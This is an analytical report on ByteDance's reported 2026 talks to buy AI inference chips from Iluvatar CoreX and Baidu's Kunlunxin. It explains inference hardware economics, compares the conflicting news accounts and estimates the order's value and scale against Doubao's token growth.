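# ByteDance's 2026 talks to buy AI inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX and Baidu

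## Inference chips and the companies involved

In June 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was in talks to buy at least 50,000 AI chips that year from the Shanghai chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX, and was also considering chips from Baidu. The report, which The Standard carried in Hong Kong, cited two unnamed people who said the details could still change. Iluvatar CoreX is far smaller than Nvidia, but ByteDance can consider it partly because the chips would mostly be used for inference, to run services such as ByteDance's Doubao chatbot.

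A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input into an output. Inputs and outputs are made of tokens, which are units of text, image or video data. A text token is typically a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Training means building the model by adjusting its parameters using data, and inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Companies do both on AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Nvidia is its leading maker.

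### The companies

ByteDance, based in Beijing, owns TikTok and the Chinese video app Douyin. Its family of AI models and its chatbot app are both called Doubao. Its cloud business, Volcano Engine, sells other companies access to the Doubao models and publishes counts of the tokens the models process.

Iluvatar CoreX sells GPGPUs, graphics-type processors for general computing. The company's *Annual Report 2025* divides them into the Tiangai (TG) series for training, which brought in 583.7 million yuan that year, and the Zhikai (ZK) series for inference, which brought in 338.9 million. Training chips can also run finished models, and Iluvatar has compared a new Tiangai chip with Nvidia's H200 on inference, according to DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026). Until recently the company sold almost entirely to government buyers, according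 to The Next Web's *ByteDance is in talks to buy AI chips from China's Iluvatar CoreX* (2026).

Baidu, best known for its search engine, controls Kunlunxin, which designs AI chips of the same name. One of Reuters's sources said that Tencent, another large Chinese internet company, already buys the chips.

### How training differs from inference

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the example of a model with 13 billion parameters. Training it might take 40 gigabytes (GB) for the parameters, 100 GB for the running statistics used to adjust them, and about 2.5 terabytes for intermediate results. Running the trained model takes 26 GB for one copy of the parameters, plus some working memory for each user.

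Training needs more than a single accelerator can hold, so developers spread the job over many. Usually all of them must finish a step and exchange results before any can start the next, so one slow chip or link delays the rest. In its annual report, Iluvatar CoreX calls the links between chips a key competitive factor because they directly affect how much of a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs does useful work.

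During inference, a user is waiting for the answer. A chatbot has to start replying within seconds and then keep up a tolerable pace for each user, whereas a training run can take weeks and only its total speed matters.

### The two phases of a request

When a request arrives, the model first processes the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill. For each prompt token, the chip computes and stores some intermediate values, known as the key-value cache, that the model will need again when it handles later tokens. The chip loads each weight from memory once and applies it to hundreds or thousands of prompt tokens, so the speed of prefill depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, not on how fast it loads weights. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer.

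The model then generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chip cannot compute them in parallel. For every token, the chip rereads the model's weights and the cache from memory, does a little arithmetic with each number, and adds the new token's values to the cache. Decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from memory each second. Makers of fast accelerators therefore place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a scarce and expensive type of stacked memory, beside the processor.

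According to *FengHuang* (2025), Alibaba's model Qwen3 moves roughly 100 times as much data per calculation in decode as in prefill. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) point out that prefill resembles training while decode does not, and that nobody had yet designed a GPU solely for language-model inference. They write that the inference versions of such chips were historically scaled-down training systems, which makes them inefficient at decode.

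*SPAD* (2025) found exceptions to the rule in simulations. Prefill became more sensitive to bandwidth when prompts were very short or very long, and decode came closer to being limited by arithmetic when a chip served many users at once.

### How memory bandwidth caps speed

A chip cannot produce a token faster than it can read the data which that token requires. For one user, then:

time per token ≥ (size of weights + size of cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

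*Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) applies this to a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, on Nvidia's H100. The weights come to 70 GB and the chip reads 3.35 TB a second, so reading them for each token takes at least 21 milliseconds. One user therefore gets at most 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip calculates.

Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all. At the roughly one quadrillion operations per second that Ali and colleagues list for the H100, this arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds. A pass through the weights takes 21 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. For a 1,000-token prompt, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, at about 140 milliseconds, because the chip still needs only one pass through them.

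Serving many users together uses the idle units. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce one token for each user in the group, or batch, so total output rises with little extra time per step. The gain is limited because the chip must also read a separate cache for each user. How To Scale Your Model calculates the effect for the 13-billion-parameter model on eight of Google's TPU v5e accelerators, with about 8,000 tokens of context per user. The table gives the theoretical maximum output for the model as built and for a variant whose cache is one-fifth the size. The per-user figures are the total output divided by the number of users.

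| Users in the batch | Total tokens/s, full cache | Per user | Total tokens/s, small cache | Per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 201 | 201 | 240 | 240 |
| 8 | 659 | 82 | 1,429 | 179 |
| 16 | 788 | 49 | 2,212 | 138 |
| 64 | 923 | 14 | 3,757 | 59 |

Memory runs out at around 16 users with the full cache, so its 64-user figure is hypothetical. The small cache leaves enough memory for 64 users. At that load, the same eight chips produce almost 16 times as many tokens in total as they would for one user, and each user still gets 59 tokens a second. An operator with heavy traffic can fill batches this large all day.

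These calculations also show why a chip with slow arithmetic can still be good at inference. In *MegaScale-Infer*, a paper from ByteDance's AI research group, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compare two Nvidia chips. The H20 has 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed, but its memory is about a fifth faster and it costs about a third as much. On the 70-billion-parameter model above, an H20 could generate up to 59 tokens a second for one user, against 49 for the H800. But it would take nearly a second to process a 1,000-token prompt, compared with about 0.14 seconds for the H800.

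### Mixing chips from several makers

Inference requests from different users are independent of each other. If a copy of the model fits on one chip or one server, an operator can run separate servers with Nvidia, Huawei and Iluvatar chips and send each new request to any server with spare capacity. Slower servers handle fewer requests without holding up the faster ones. A training run on the same mix of chips would tend to move at the speed of the slowest. A weak chip is still worth using for inference if it generates tokens fast enough for users and at a competitive cost per token, including the cost of moving software off CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

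Lv and Chen (2026) report in *ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, that ByteDance has separated its supply chains for training and inference chips. Li Yuxuan, head of AI infrastructure technology at the Chinese model developer ModelBest, told them that Chinese chips are already usable for inference, so a wider range of suppliers is now viable for large commercial deployments. Li added that big internet companies use several vendors to secure supply, bargain harder and cut costs.

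Li's explanation is that inference depends less than training does on memory bandwidth, software and the links between chips. The point about links holds for any model that fits in one server, but the point about bandwidth is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above, because token generation uses up memory bandwidth.

Usable chips also vary widely in performance. *PDD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Infinigence-AI and several universities, compares accelerators from five vendors with a server of eight H100s. Each request had a 64,000-token prompt, 90% of it already cached, and a 512-token answer. The weakest hardware reached 24.7% of the H100 server's throughput in prefill and 3.5% in decode, while the strongest reached 81% and 210%. The paper does not name the vendors, and it used one model for three of the chips and another for two, so the results are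 not direct evidence about Iluvatar or Kunlunxin. But the sixtyfold spread in decode throughput is a good reason for a buyer to test each chip on its own traffic before ordering 50,000.

This unevenness also lets an operator divide the work by phase. Ma and Patterson note that prefill and decode often already run on different servers, with the cache passing from one to the other. A chip that is mediocre at prefill but excellent at decode can then do only decode. Splitting the phases between chips from different makers is newer and harder, partly because the chips store the cache in different formats. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) proposes a transfer module that converts between the formats, with the stated aim of reducing dependence on a single vendor. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) presents what it describes as the first such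 system with different kinds of memory for prefill and decode to run on real hardware rather than in simulation.

ByteDance's engineers have also split decode itself between two kinds of chip. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, the "experts". Zhu and colleagues ran the experts, which need arithmetic, on Nvidia's L40S, and the part of the model that reads the cache on the H20. Per unit of hardware cost, this produced up to 1.86 times as many tokens as the better of two existing systems, neither of which could combine the two chips. Mixing chips explains only some of that gain, because the same software was up to 1.9 times as productive when all the chips were the same kind. Both kinds came from Nvidia, so the engineers did not have to make two companies' software work together. The experiment does show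 that ByteDance knew by early 2025 how to match different chips to different parts of one inference job.

### Where mixing gets harder

All of this is harder with the largest models, which do not fit on a few chips. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, observe that frontier models far exceed the memory of any single device, which makes fast links between chips a basic requirement. Mixture-of-experts models add to the problem because all their experts have to stay in memory, even though each token uses only a few. They also divide each batch among the experts, so each expert processes fewer tokens at once. Zhu and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's A100 needs about 156 tokens in a batch to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. In a model that sends each token to two of eight experts, a batch of that size gives each expert 39 tokens on average, which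 uses only a quarter of the units' capacity.

When an operator splits a model across chips, the chips must exchange results many times per token. The messages are small, so the delay in each exchange matters more than the link's capacity. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* gives a minimum of 30 microseconds for one common type of exchange within a server of H100s, even for a single byte. A 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, split across eight chips in the usual way, needs two such exchanges per layer, which add 4.8 milliseconds per token. Splitting the weights eight ways cuts the time to read them from 21 milliseconds to 2.6, for a total of about 7.4. If each exchange took three times as long, the total would be 17 milliseconds, not much faster than the 21 milliseconds on one chip.

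Chips that work this closely together normally come from one maker, because each maker has its own links and communication software. A buyer can still run linked groups from different makers side by side, but the chips within each group have to perform well together. Chinese chipmakers now compete on software and whole systems as well as the speed of single chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026), which names Huawei and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head.

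Long contexts strain memory and slow generation even for models of moderate size. In the example from Ali and colleagues, a context of 128,000 tokens adds about 20 GB of cache for a single user. With the 70 GB of weights, that exceeds an H100's 80 GB of memory. Even on a chip with the same bandwidth and enough memory, the maximum speed for that user would fall from 48 tokens a second to 37, and less memory would be left for other users in the batch.

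A long cache is also slow to move. Wang and colleagues measured transfers of 1 to 20 seconds over ordinary network lines between data centres, for answers that took only 1 to 7.5 seconds to generate. They therefore begin the answer on chips near the prefill servers while the cache is still being transferred. This cut the wait for the first token by about 46% for the slowest tenth of requests, but it requires some chips suited to decode at both sites.

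## What was reported in June 2026

Reuters published its report as an exclusive on 15 June 2026, citing two sources who declined to be named because the talks were not public. The sources expected Iluvatar to ship at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance during 2026, mostly for inference, as ByteDance sought more users for Doubao. The full text, in Business Recorder's *ByteDance in talks with China's Iluvatar CoreX to purchase AI chips* (2026), gives no quantity for Baidu's Kunlunxin chips.

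A deal would make Iluvatar ByteDance's third major Chinese supplier of GPUs, after Huawei and the AI chip designer Cambricon. (Reuters seems to use "GPU" for AI accelerators of any design.) One source said Iluvatar had so far mainly supplied government projects, which The Next Web's retelling strengthened to "almost entirely". ByteDance, Iluvatar, Baidu and Tencent did not respond to Reuters, so no company had confirmed the talks.

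The figure of 50,000 was a forecast of deliveries. The Next Web noted the same day that it was an expectation for the year, not a signed commitment. A summary line above the Reuters text in Stockopedia's *ByteDance in talks with China's Iluvatar CoreX to purchase AI chips* instead says that ByteDance was in talks to purchase at least 50,000 chips. The number purchased could differ from the number delivered, since a contract might cover more chips than Iluvatar can deliver by December, or deliveries might fall behind the contract.

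### How the later accounts differ

On 18 June Yicai published an account by Lv and Chen, based on its own industry sources, that still described the deal as under negotiation and put the volume at 50,000 chips. A Chinese news item about Yicai's reporting, 东方财富网's *字节跳动加量采购国产芯片 国产算力有望迈入供需两旺格局* (2026), gives the figure as "at least" 50,000, mainly for inference, so the English version probably does not mean a smaller order.

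Yicai's main addition was that, according to its sources, the talks covered Iluvatar's Tiangai training chips as well as its Zhikai inference chips. Reuters had described the chips only by their intended use, "mostly for inference", which leaves room for some training chips. Lv and Chen also give each Chinese supplier a role. Huawei's Ascend chips handle training on large clusters, Cambricon's handle some of the more demanding inference, and Zhikai chips would serve heavy online traffic. That leaves no obvious role for Tiangai chips, unless ByteDance wants a second source of training chips or plans to run finished models on them.

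The South China Morning Post went further that afternoon. In *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?*, Liu (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that ByteDance had "quietly bought" tens of thousands of Iluvatar processors at a favourable price. The same people said ByteDance was talking to a few other Chinese chipmakers about possible orders. Analysts told the newspaper that Iluvatar's peers among the second-tier chipmakers, those smaller than Huawei and Cambricon, included Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame. ByteDance and Iluvatar did not immediately respond to the newspaper's questions.

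The Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES covered the story twice. On 16 June, *ByteDance in talks for Iluvatar, Baidu Kunlunxin AI chips* described talks, much as Reuters had. On 25 June, Chen (2026) wrote in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* that a "reported plan to purchase" at least 50,000 inference chips could become one of the biggest commercial wins yet for China's AI chip industry. The headline used a stronger term than "plan", calling the purchases "reported AI chip orders".

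| Account | Status | Volume | Product | Price | Sourcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters, 15 June, in Business Recorder | In talks, terms not final | At least 50,000 in 2026 | AI chips, mostly for inference | No deal price; a broker's average for Zhikai | Two unnamed people |
| Yicai, 18 June, by Lv and Chen | In talks | 50,000 | Zhikai and Tiangai | – | Unnamed industry sources |
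| South China Morning Post, 18 June, by Liu | Already bought | Tens of thousands | AI processors | "Favourable" | Two unnamed people |
| DIGITIMES, 25 June, by Chen | Reported plan to purchase | At least 50,000 | Inference chips | – | Refers to a reported plan |

The main conflict between the reports is whether the deal had closed. Reuters described talks on 15 June, and the South China Morning Post described a completed purchase on 18 June. The two companies could have closed the deal in between, but Yicai's sources still spoke of negotiations on the 18th.

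Liu's sources might instead have meant an earlier, separate purchase, but that seems unlikely if the chips had arrived by the end of 2025. Iluvatar shipped 45,000 chips in all of 2025, according to the market research firm IDC, as cited in DoNews' *5万GPU芯片大采购背后* (2026). Tens of thousands for ByteDance would have been a large part of that, and Reuters's source would then have been unlikely to describe Iluvatar as mainly a government supplier. A separate purchase early in 2026 is still possible, but Reuters and Yicai both treated ByteDance as a prospective customer, which would be odd if it had already bought chips.

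The simplest explanation is that all the accounts concern one deal, which some people close to it considered settled and others did not. Buyer and seller can agree on a price and quantity well before they sign anything. The volumes are also compatible, since "tens of thousands" could easily mean 50,000. This is only a guess, and the number of reports supports it less than it seems to, because Reuters, Yicai and the South China Morning Post all relied on unnamed people, some of whom may have been the same.

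Other coverage made the deal sound firmer without adding evidence. The DoNews commentary of 25 June states that ByteDance had just released a plan to buy at least 50,000 chips, though it later discusses what would follow "if" the deal were completed. None of the news reports mentions such an announcement.

### What the order would be worth

None of the accounts gives a price for the deal. Reuters did cite a research note by the Chinese broker Huatai Securities, which estimated that Zhikai chips sold for 12,000 yuan each on average. At that price:

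50,000 chips × 12,000 yuan = 600 million yuan

At the exchange rate given with the Reuters text on Stockopedia, 6.7584 yuan to the dollar, 600 million yuan is about $89 million. The order's 50,000 chips exceed the 45,000 that IDC says Iluvatar shipped to all its customers in 2025. The Next Web called a 50,000-chip order "a different order of business entirely" for the company. That is fair for the volume, but 600 million yuan is only about 60% of Iluvatar's 2025 revenue of roughly 1 billion yuan.

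The discount is the first of two things that could change the order's value substantially. If the "favourable" price that Liu reported meant 20% below Huatai's average, the order would come to 480 million yuan. Nobody has reported the actual discount, so the 20% is only an illustration. A large first-time buyer could plausibly get a larger discount.

The mix of chips matters more because training chips cost more. Public figures imply a rough price for Tiangai. At 12,000 yuan per chip, Zhikai's 2025 revenue of 338.9 million yuan represents about 28,000 chips. Subtracting these from IDC's 45,000 leaves about 17,000 Tiangai chips, which brought in 583.7 million yuan, or about 35,000 yuan each.

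Huatai's numbers give a somewhat higher price. The broker forecast that shipments would rise 139% in 2026 to more than 100,000, which implies about 42,000 or slightly more in 2025. That leaves about 14,000 Tiangai chips, at up to 43,000 yuan each. Both results assume that Huatai's average price applies to 2025 and that none of the revenue comes from servers built around the chips.

| What ByteDance buys | Value, million yuan | Value, $ million | Share of 2025 revenue |
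| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 Zhikai, 20% discount | 480 | 71 | 48% |
| 50,000 Zhikai, Huatai's price | 600 | 89 | 60% |
| 40,000 Zhikai and 10,000 Tiangai | 830–910 | 123–135 | 83–91% |
| 25,000 of each | 1,175–1,375 | 174–203 | 118–138% |

The figure of 600 million yuan is best taken as the value of an all-Zhikai order at the average price, not as a central estimate. If Tiangai chips made up a fifth of the order, its value would rise by about half, and an even split would roughly double it. That is about the most the order could be worth if "mostly for inference" means mostly Zhikai chips, but ByteDance could also use Tiangai chips for inference, and then the value could be higher.

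Huatai's revenue forecast also fits poorly with such an order. The broker expected Iluvatar's revenue to triple to 3.04 billion yuan in 2026. If about 90% of that again came from chips, 100,000 chips would sell for an average of about 27,000 yuan, more than twice the Zhikai price. If half of them went to ByteDance at 12,000 yuan each, the other half would have to average about 43,000 yuan, the top of the range estimated above for Tiangai. So Huatai may have expected a more expensive mix, higher prices for new models, or no ByteDance order of this kind.

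Reuters did not say whether the forecast already included ByteDance. If it did, Iluvatar's other customers would take a little over 50,000 chips, not many more than the company sold in total in 2025. If it did not, the order would raise shipments to about 150,000, and Iluvatar would need to find the manufacturing capacity to make that many.

### The market reaction

Iluvatar's shares jumped on 15 June, but much of the gain quickly disappeared. 金融界's *天数智芯拉升，据报字节跳动正与其洽谈购买人工智能推理芯片事宜* (2026), timed at 11:30 that morning, reported a 15% gain and also recorded a rise in Baidu's shares. Reuters put Iluvatar's gain at 12% when it updated its story. On the web portal Sina, 新浪网's *港股异动* (2026) reported that the shares had risen more than 13% before noon but were then up only 4.17%, at HK$549.50. That notice probably describes the same day, in which case the shares had closed at about HK$527.50 before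 the Reuters report.

The shares then slipped below that level. On 18 June, after Yicai's account had been published, they opened 7.6% higher at HK$559.50, according to a second notice on 新浪网, which implies a close of HK$520 the day before. On 22 June they reached a record HK$683, and the company's market value passed HK$170 billion. 中金在线's *港股异动丨天数智芯涨超8%，再创历史新高，市值突破1700亿港元* (2026) linked the rise to the week-old Reuters report, although the South China Morning Post had by then reported a completed purchase.

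Between the close on 17 June and that record, Iluvatar's market value rose by about HK$40 billion, or $5 billion. This is more than fifty times the estimated value of an all-Zhikai order, so the order alone cannot justify the rise. Investors may have expected ByteDance to buy more chips later, or other internet companies to buy them too. The DoNews commentary mentioned reports that Alibaba was also in contact with Iluvatar.

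Investors were also buying other Chinese chip stocks. Cambricon's shares rose more than 16% to a record on 18 June, according to 华尔街见闻's *寒武纪再创新高，否认向互联网厂商大量供货*. The headline says Cambricon denied supplying internet companies in large volumes, but the company representative quoted below it only dismissed notes of a supposed meeting as an online rumour and said Cambricon had held no such meeting recently. The remark does not contradict the reports that Cambricon supplies ByteDance.

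DoNews suggested that the jump in Iluvatar's shares seemed to confirm the news of the purchase. But the shares rose in response to that news, so the jump shows at most that investors found the story credible.

Iluvatar raised money while its shares were high. Cao (2026), in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*, reported on 9 July that Iluvatar was offering 14.9 million shares at HK$476 each, 15% below the previous day's close, to raise HK$7.1 billion. That is about $900 million, or ten times the estimated value of the order. The shares rose 7.8% to HK$603.50 that day, even though the discounted offering would dilute existing holders.

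Iluvatar has since lost most of its market value, which fell to HK$118 billion on 22 September, according to Google Finance, and to about HK$43 billion around 20 November, according to Webull. The November figure is roughly a quarter of the 22 June level. Share prices from the two periods are not directly comparable because Iluvatar appears to have split each share into three: Webull's 52-week high of HK$887.50 is three times Google's HK$295.83. Neither service gives a reason for the fall, and it does not prove that the order failed, just as the June rise did not prove that it existed.

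### Whether the order went through

No one appears to have publicly confirmed a contract, denied the talks or reported a delivery between the June reports and early December 2026. The most recent known account of the deal's status is *Iluvatar CoreX seeks to raise $850m* (Dina, 2026), which The Next Web published on 8 July. It called demand for Iluvatar's chips "no longer hypothetical" but still described the company as in talks with ByteDance. The article linked to the site's own June story, so it may simply have repeated Reuters' report from three weeks earlier. It is therefore weak evidence against the South China Morning Post's claim that ByteDance had already bought the chips.

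The lack of news does not mean the deal collapsed. Neither company had commented in June, and ByteDance is privately held and rarely has to disclose its suppliers. Iluvatar's half-year accounts stop at 30 June, too early to show most of an order still under negotiation that month. Its full-year 2026 results will be more useful because, if it shipped 50,000 chips to ByteDance, its sales volume should be far above the 2025 level, even if the accounts do not name the customer.

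## How fast demand for Doubao grew

Reuters's sources linked the planned order to ByteDance's efforts to win more users for Doubao. A week after the report, Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, announced that the Doubao models were processing an average of more than 180 trillion tokens a day. According to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), Tan said this was 1,500 times as many as at the models' launch two years earlier and more than ten times as many as a year earlier.

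### The published token counts

Volcano Engine has announced a new figure for Doubao's daily token usage every few months. 李 (2026), in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*, puts it at 120 billion in May 2024. By that December it was about 4 trillion. KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025) gives 12.7 trillion for March 2025 and more than 30 trillion for September. The company's figure for May 2025, 16.4 trillion, is consistent with its later statement, reproduced by datayuan (2025) in *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿*, that usage rose by more than 80% between the end of May and the end of September. TechNode reported more than 50 trillion in December 2025. On 2 April 2026, Cheng (2026), in *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*, reported more than 120 trillion.

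| Month | Tokens per day | Growth since previous figure | Average growth per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 120 billion | – | – |
| December 2024 | about 4 trillion | 33-fold | 65% |
| March 2025 | 12.7 trillion | 3.2-fold | 47% |
| May 2025 | 16.4 trillion | 1.3-fold | 14% |
| September 2025 | over 30 trillion | 1.8-fold | 16% |
| December 2025 | over 50 trillion | 1.7-fold | 19% |
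| March 2026 | over 120 trillion | 2.4-fold | 34% |
| June 2026 | over 180 trillion | 1.5-fold | 14% |

The growth rates are approximate because the company usually announces when usage passes a round number rather than giving exact totals. Even so, the first three months of 2026 stand out. Daily usage rose by about 70 trillion tokens between December and March and by about 60 trillion between March and June, so Tan's statement in June that growth showed no sign of slowing is roughly true of the number of tokens added. The monthly percentage growth rate, however, fell by more than half.

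No higher total seems to have come out since June. On 5 August, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) still put the figure at more than 180 trillion, which was probably the June number repeated. But usage has very likely kept growing. The same notice put the Doubao app's monthly users at more than 382 million, and 钛媒体's *豆包死磕“10万亿”* cites 419 million for September. Doubao Work, an agent product for businesses, passed 8 million daily users within three months of launch, according to DoNews' *豆包工作上线三个月，DAU 已突破 800万* (2026).

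### The twelve-fold claim

In its 15 June coverage of the chip talks, the website Startup Fortune gave a much lower growth figure. It said daily tokens had grown roughly twelve-fold in eighteen months, from 4 trillion to 50 trillion, and credited Reuters. The Reuters text that The Standard carried has no such figure.

The ratio is correct for the twelve months from December 2024, when usage was about 4 trillion, to December 2025, when it passed 50 trillion. The article appeared eighteen months after December 2024, so the writer probably had the right starting point but mistook a six-month-old total for the current one. Usage grew about 45-fold from December 2024 to June 2026, reaching 180 trillion, so the claim understated growth by a factor of more than three.

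Usage rose 11-fold in the most recent year, from 16.4 trillion in May 2025 to 180 trillion in June 2026. That is close to twelvefold and consistent with Tan's "more than ten times".

### Where the tokens come from

The rise in Doubao's user numbers explains only part of the growth in demand. The app had just over 100 million daily users in December 2025, according to TechNode, and more than 200 million in the first half of 2026. Over about the same period, the models' token count rose 3.6-fold. In April, Tan credited the growth to AI video generation and the spread of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps.

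Agents use far more tokens than chatbots because they call the model repeatedly. They look up information, read the context, use software tools and process the results (TechNode, *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows*, 2026). Each call usually includes the history of the task so far. If an agent has 50,000 tokens of history and takes 20 steps, it processes a million tokens of history, even if it writes only a few thousand.

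Coding agents can run like this for hours. 张's *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线* describes a chip-design task on which Doubao 2.1 Pro worked for nearly 18 hours, going through nine rounds of revision and producing 1,303 lines of code. In another demonstration, a developer had more than 500 agents build a 3D city together, using software tools over a thousand times.

Tan also named video as a driver of demand. ByteDance launched its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, in the middle of the fastest recent period of growth. Tan told the Chinese business publication 36Kr that Seedance had brought in more than half of Volcano Engine's revenue from selling access to models that year, according to KrASIA's *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*. Seedance's share of tokens could be very different, since video and text tokens may be priced differently.

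Business use is also spreading. The number of Volcano Engine customers that had each used more than a trillion tokens rose from 100 at the end of 2025 to 140 in early April 2026 and more than 200 in June. Cheng describes the trillion as a cumulative total, while 证券时报 describes it as a yearly one. At a trillion tokens each, 200 customers would account for only 200 trillion, little more than one day of Doubao's traffic in June, though some of them surely use much more than the minimum.

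Market figures suggest that outside customers accounted for a small part of Doubao's token use in 2025. Models on China's public clouds processed 1,944 trillion tokens that year, and Volcano Engine had 49.5% of the market, according to 证券时报. That comes to about 960 trillion tokens, or 2.6 trillion a day. Total Doubao use averaged roughly 22 trillion tokens a day in 2025, assuming it grew linearly between the totals in the table. If the two counts are comparable, public-cloud customers accounted for about 12% of Doubao use, and most of the rest probably came from ByteDance's own products. The share may have changed in 2026, as agents and Seedance brought in more business customers.

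### Doubao's share of China's total

National totals are a poor check on these numbers because they imply very different shares for Doubao in March and June. China's National Data Administration put the country's usage at more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026). Doubao's 120 trillion would be at most 86% of that. For June, TechNode gives a national total of more than 500 trillion, and Doubao's 180 trillion would be at most 36% of that.

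For both shares to be right, usage of all other models in China would have had to rise from about 20 trillion tokens a day to 320 trillion in three months. That 16-fold rise is hard to believe, although some rivals did grow very fast. Tencent said its Hunyuan 3 model recorded 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2. More likely, the June total covered more companies or more kinds of use.

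Overseas usage could also explain part of the mismatch, since a national total might leave those tokens out. The Chinese business publication LatePost, cited by CnTechPost, reported that ByteDance's usage was mainly domestic but that its overseas business was growing rapidly. The June share is the more plausible of the two, given that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and many smaller developers all run large services, but neither share is reliable enough to show whether Doubao was gaining or losing ground.

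### Why tokens do not translate directly into chips

ByteDance did not necessarily need 11 times as many chips to handle 11 times as many tokens, because much of the count is input that the models have already processed. When an agent resends its history, the chip can reuse the stored key-value cache and skip most of the prefill work. Volcano Engine's prices for Doubao 2.1 Pro reflect this, at 6 yuan per million tokens for new input, 1.2 yuan for cached input and 30 yuan for output.

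The company also gives an average cost of 1.96 yuan per million tokens for coding and agent work, according to 张. If that average comes from the list prices, it limits what the traffic can look like. The cached share is lowest if all the remaining tokens are new input, the cheaper of the other two kinds:

1.2 × cached share + 6 × (1 − cached share) = 1.96

By this calculation, at least 84% of the traffic must be cached input and at most 2.6% can be output. One mix that fits is 90% cached input, 8.8% new input and 1.2% output. In that mix, the models generate about one of every 80 tokens that Volcano Engine counts.

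Model size also matters, because a token from a small model can cost a tenth or less of what a token from a large model costs. ByteDance sells both kinds and has added lighter versions over time.

A more efficient model can lower the token count while doing the same work. In October 2025 Volcano Engine let customers choose how long Doubao 1.6 reasons before it answers. According to the company's announcement, as reproduced by datayuan, the model at its low setting produced 77.5% fewer output tokens than the previous version's single reasoning mode, with no loss of quality.

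Seedance, a video model, computes many tokens together, whereas a language model generates them one at a time. 高 and 陈 (2026) write in the LatePost article *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%* that video models therefore demand less of inference chips and the links between them, though they still need a great deal of arithmetic. A chip with weak links to other chips might suit Seedance better than it would suit a large language model.

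### How much could 50,000 chips serve?

Despite these problems, a rough estimate helps to put the order in proportion. Spread evenly over the day, the June total is:

180 trillion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.1 billion tokens per second

The number of chips this requires depends on how fast each chip works, and ByteDance has not published that for Doubao. Suppose that one chip can either process 5,000 new input tokens per second or generate 500 output tokens per second, and that cached input costs nothing. The output rate is close to the theoretical maximum from How To Scale Your Model for a 13-billion-parameter model with a small cache, which works out at about 470 tokens per second for each of the eight chips. The input rate is simply ten times as high. Neither is a measurement of Iluvatar's chips. The number of chips is then:

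2.1 billion × (new input share ÷ 5,000 + output share ÷ 500)

| Assumed traffic | Cached input | New input | Output | Chips needed | Share that 50,000 could serve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All coding and agents | 90% | 8.8% | 1.2% | 87,000 | 58% |
| Mixed use | 50% | 40% | 10% | 580,000 | 9% |
| Chat with no caching | 0% | 75% | 25% | 1,350,000 | 4% |

Only the first row has any basis in published prices, and the other two are illustrations. All three treat video tokens as text. The same 180 trillion tokens could need 87,000 chips or more than a million, depending only on how much of the input is cached and how much output the models generate.

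The highest share, 58%, is almost certainly too high for Doubao as a whole. It assumes that all traffic is as heavily cached as agent work and runs on a small model. A model that uses ten times as many parameters per token would need roughly ten times as many chips. If the busiest hour also has twice the average load, the number of chips needed doubles and the shares in the table halve. A share of 1% to 10% is more realistic, which would make the order a useful addition to ByteDance's capacity but far too small to run Doubao.

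In the mixed case, the full order of 50,000 chips could handle about 15 trillion tokens a day. Doubao's daily usage was rising by about 20 trillion tokens each month in the spring of 2026, so the order would cover a little over three weeks of growth.

### What the app earns and costs

The Doubao app brings in very little money to pay for this growth. 高 and 陈 report that more than 200 million people used it each day in the first half of 2026, while its daily revenue, mostly commission on online shopping, was under 1 million yuan, or less than 0.005 yuan per user.

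LatePost estimated that the app cost tens of millions of yuan a day to run in May, based on Volcano Engine's public prices, the models' profit margin and users' habits. The estimate excludes the data centres that ByteDance built for training. Text chat costs a few fen a day for a typical user, who spends 15 to 20 minutes a day on the app. Reasoning, image recognition, and voice and video chat cost several times as much, or even tens of times as much.

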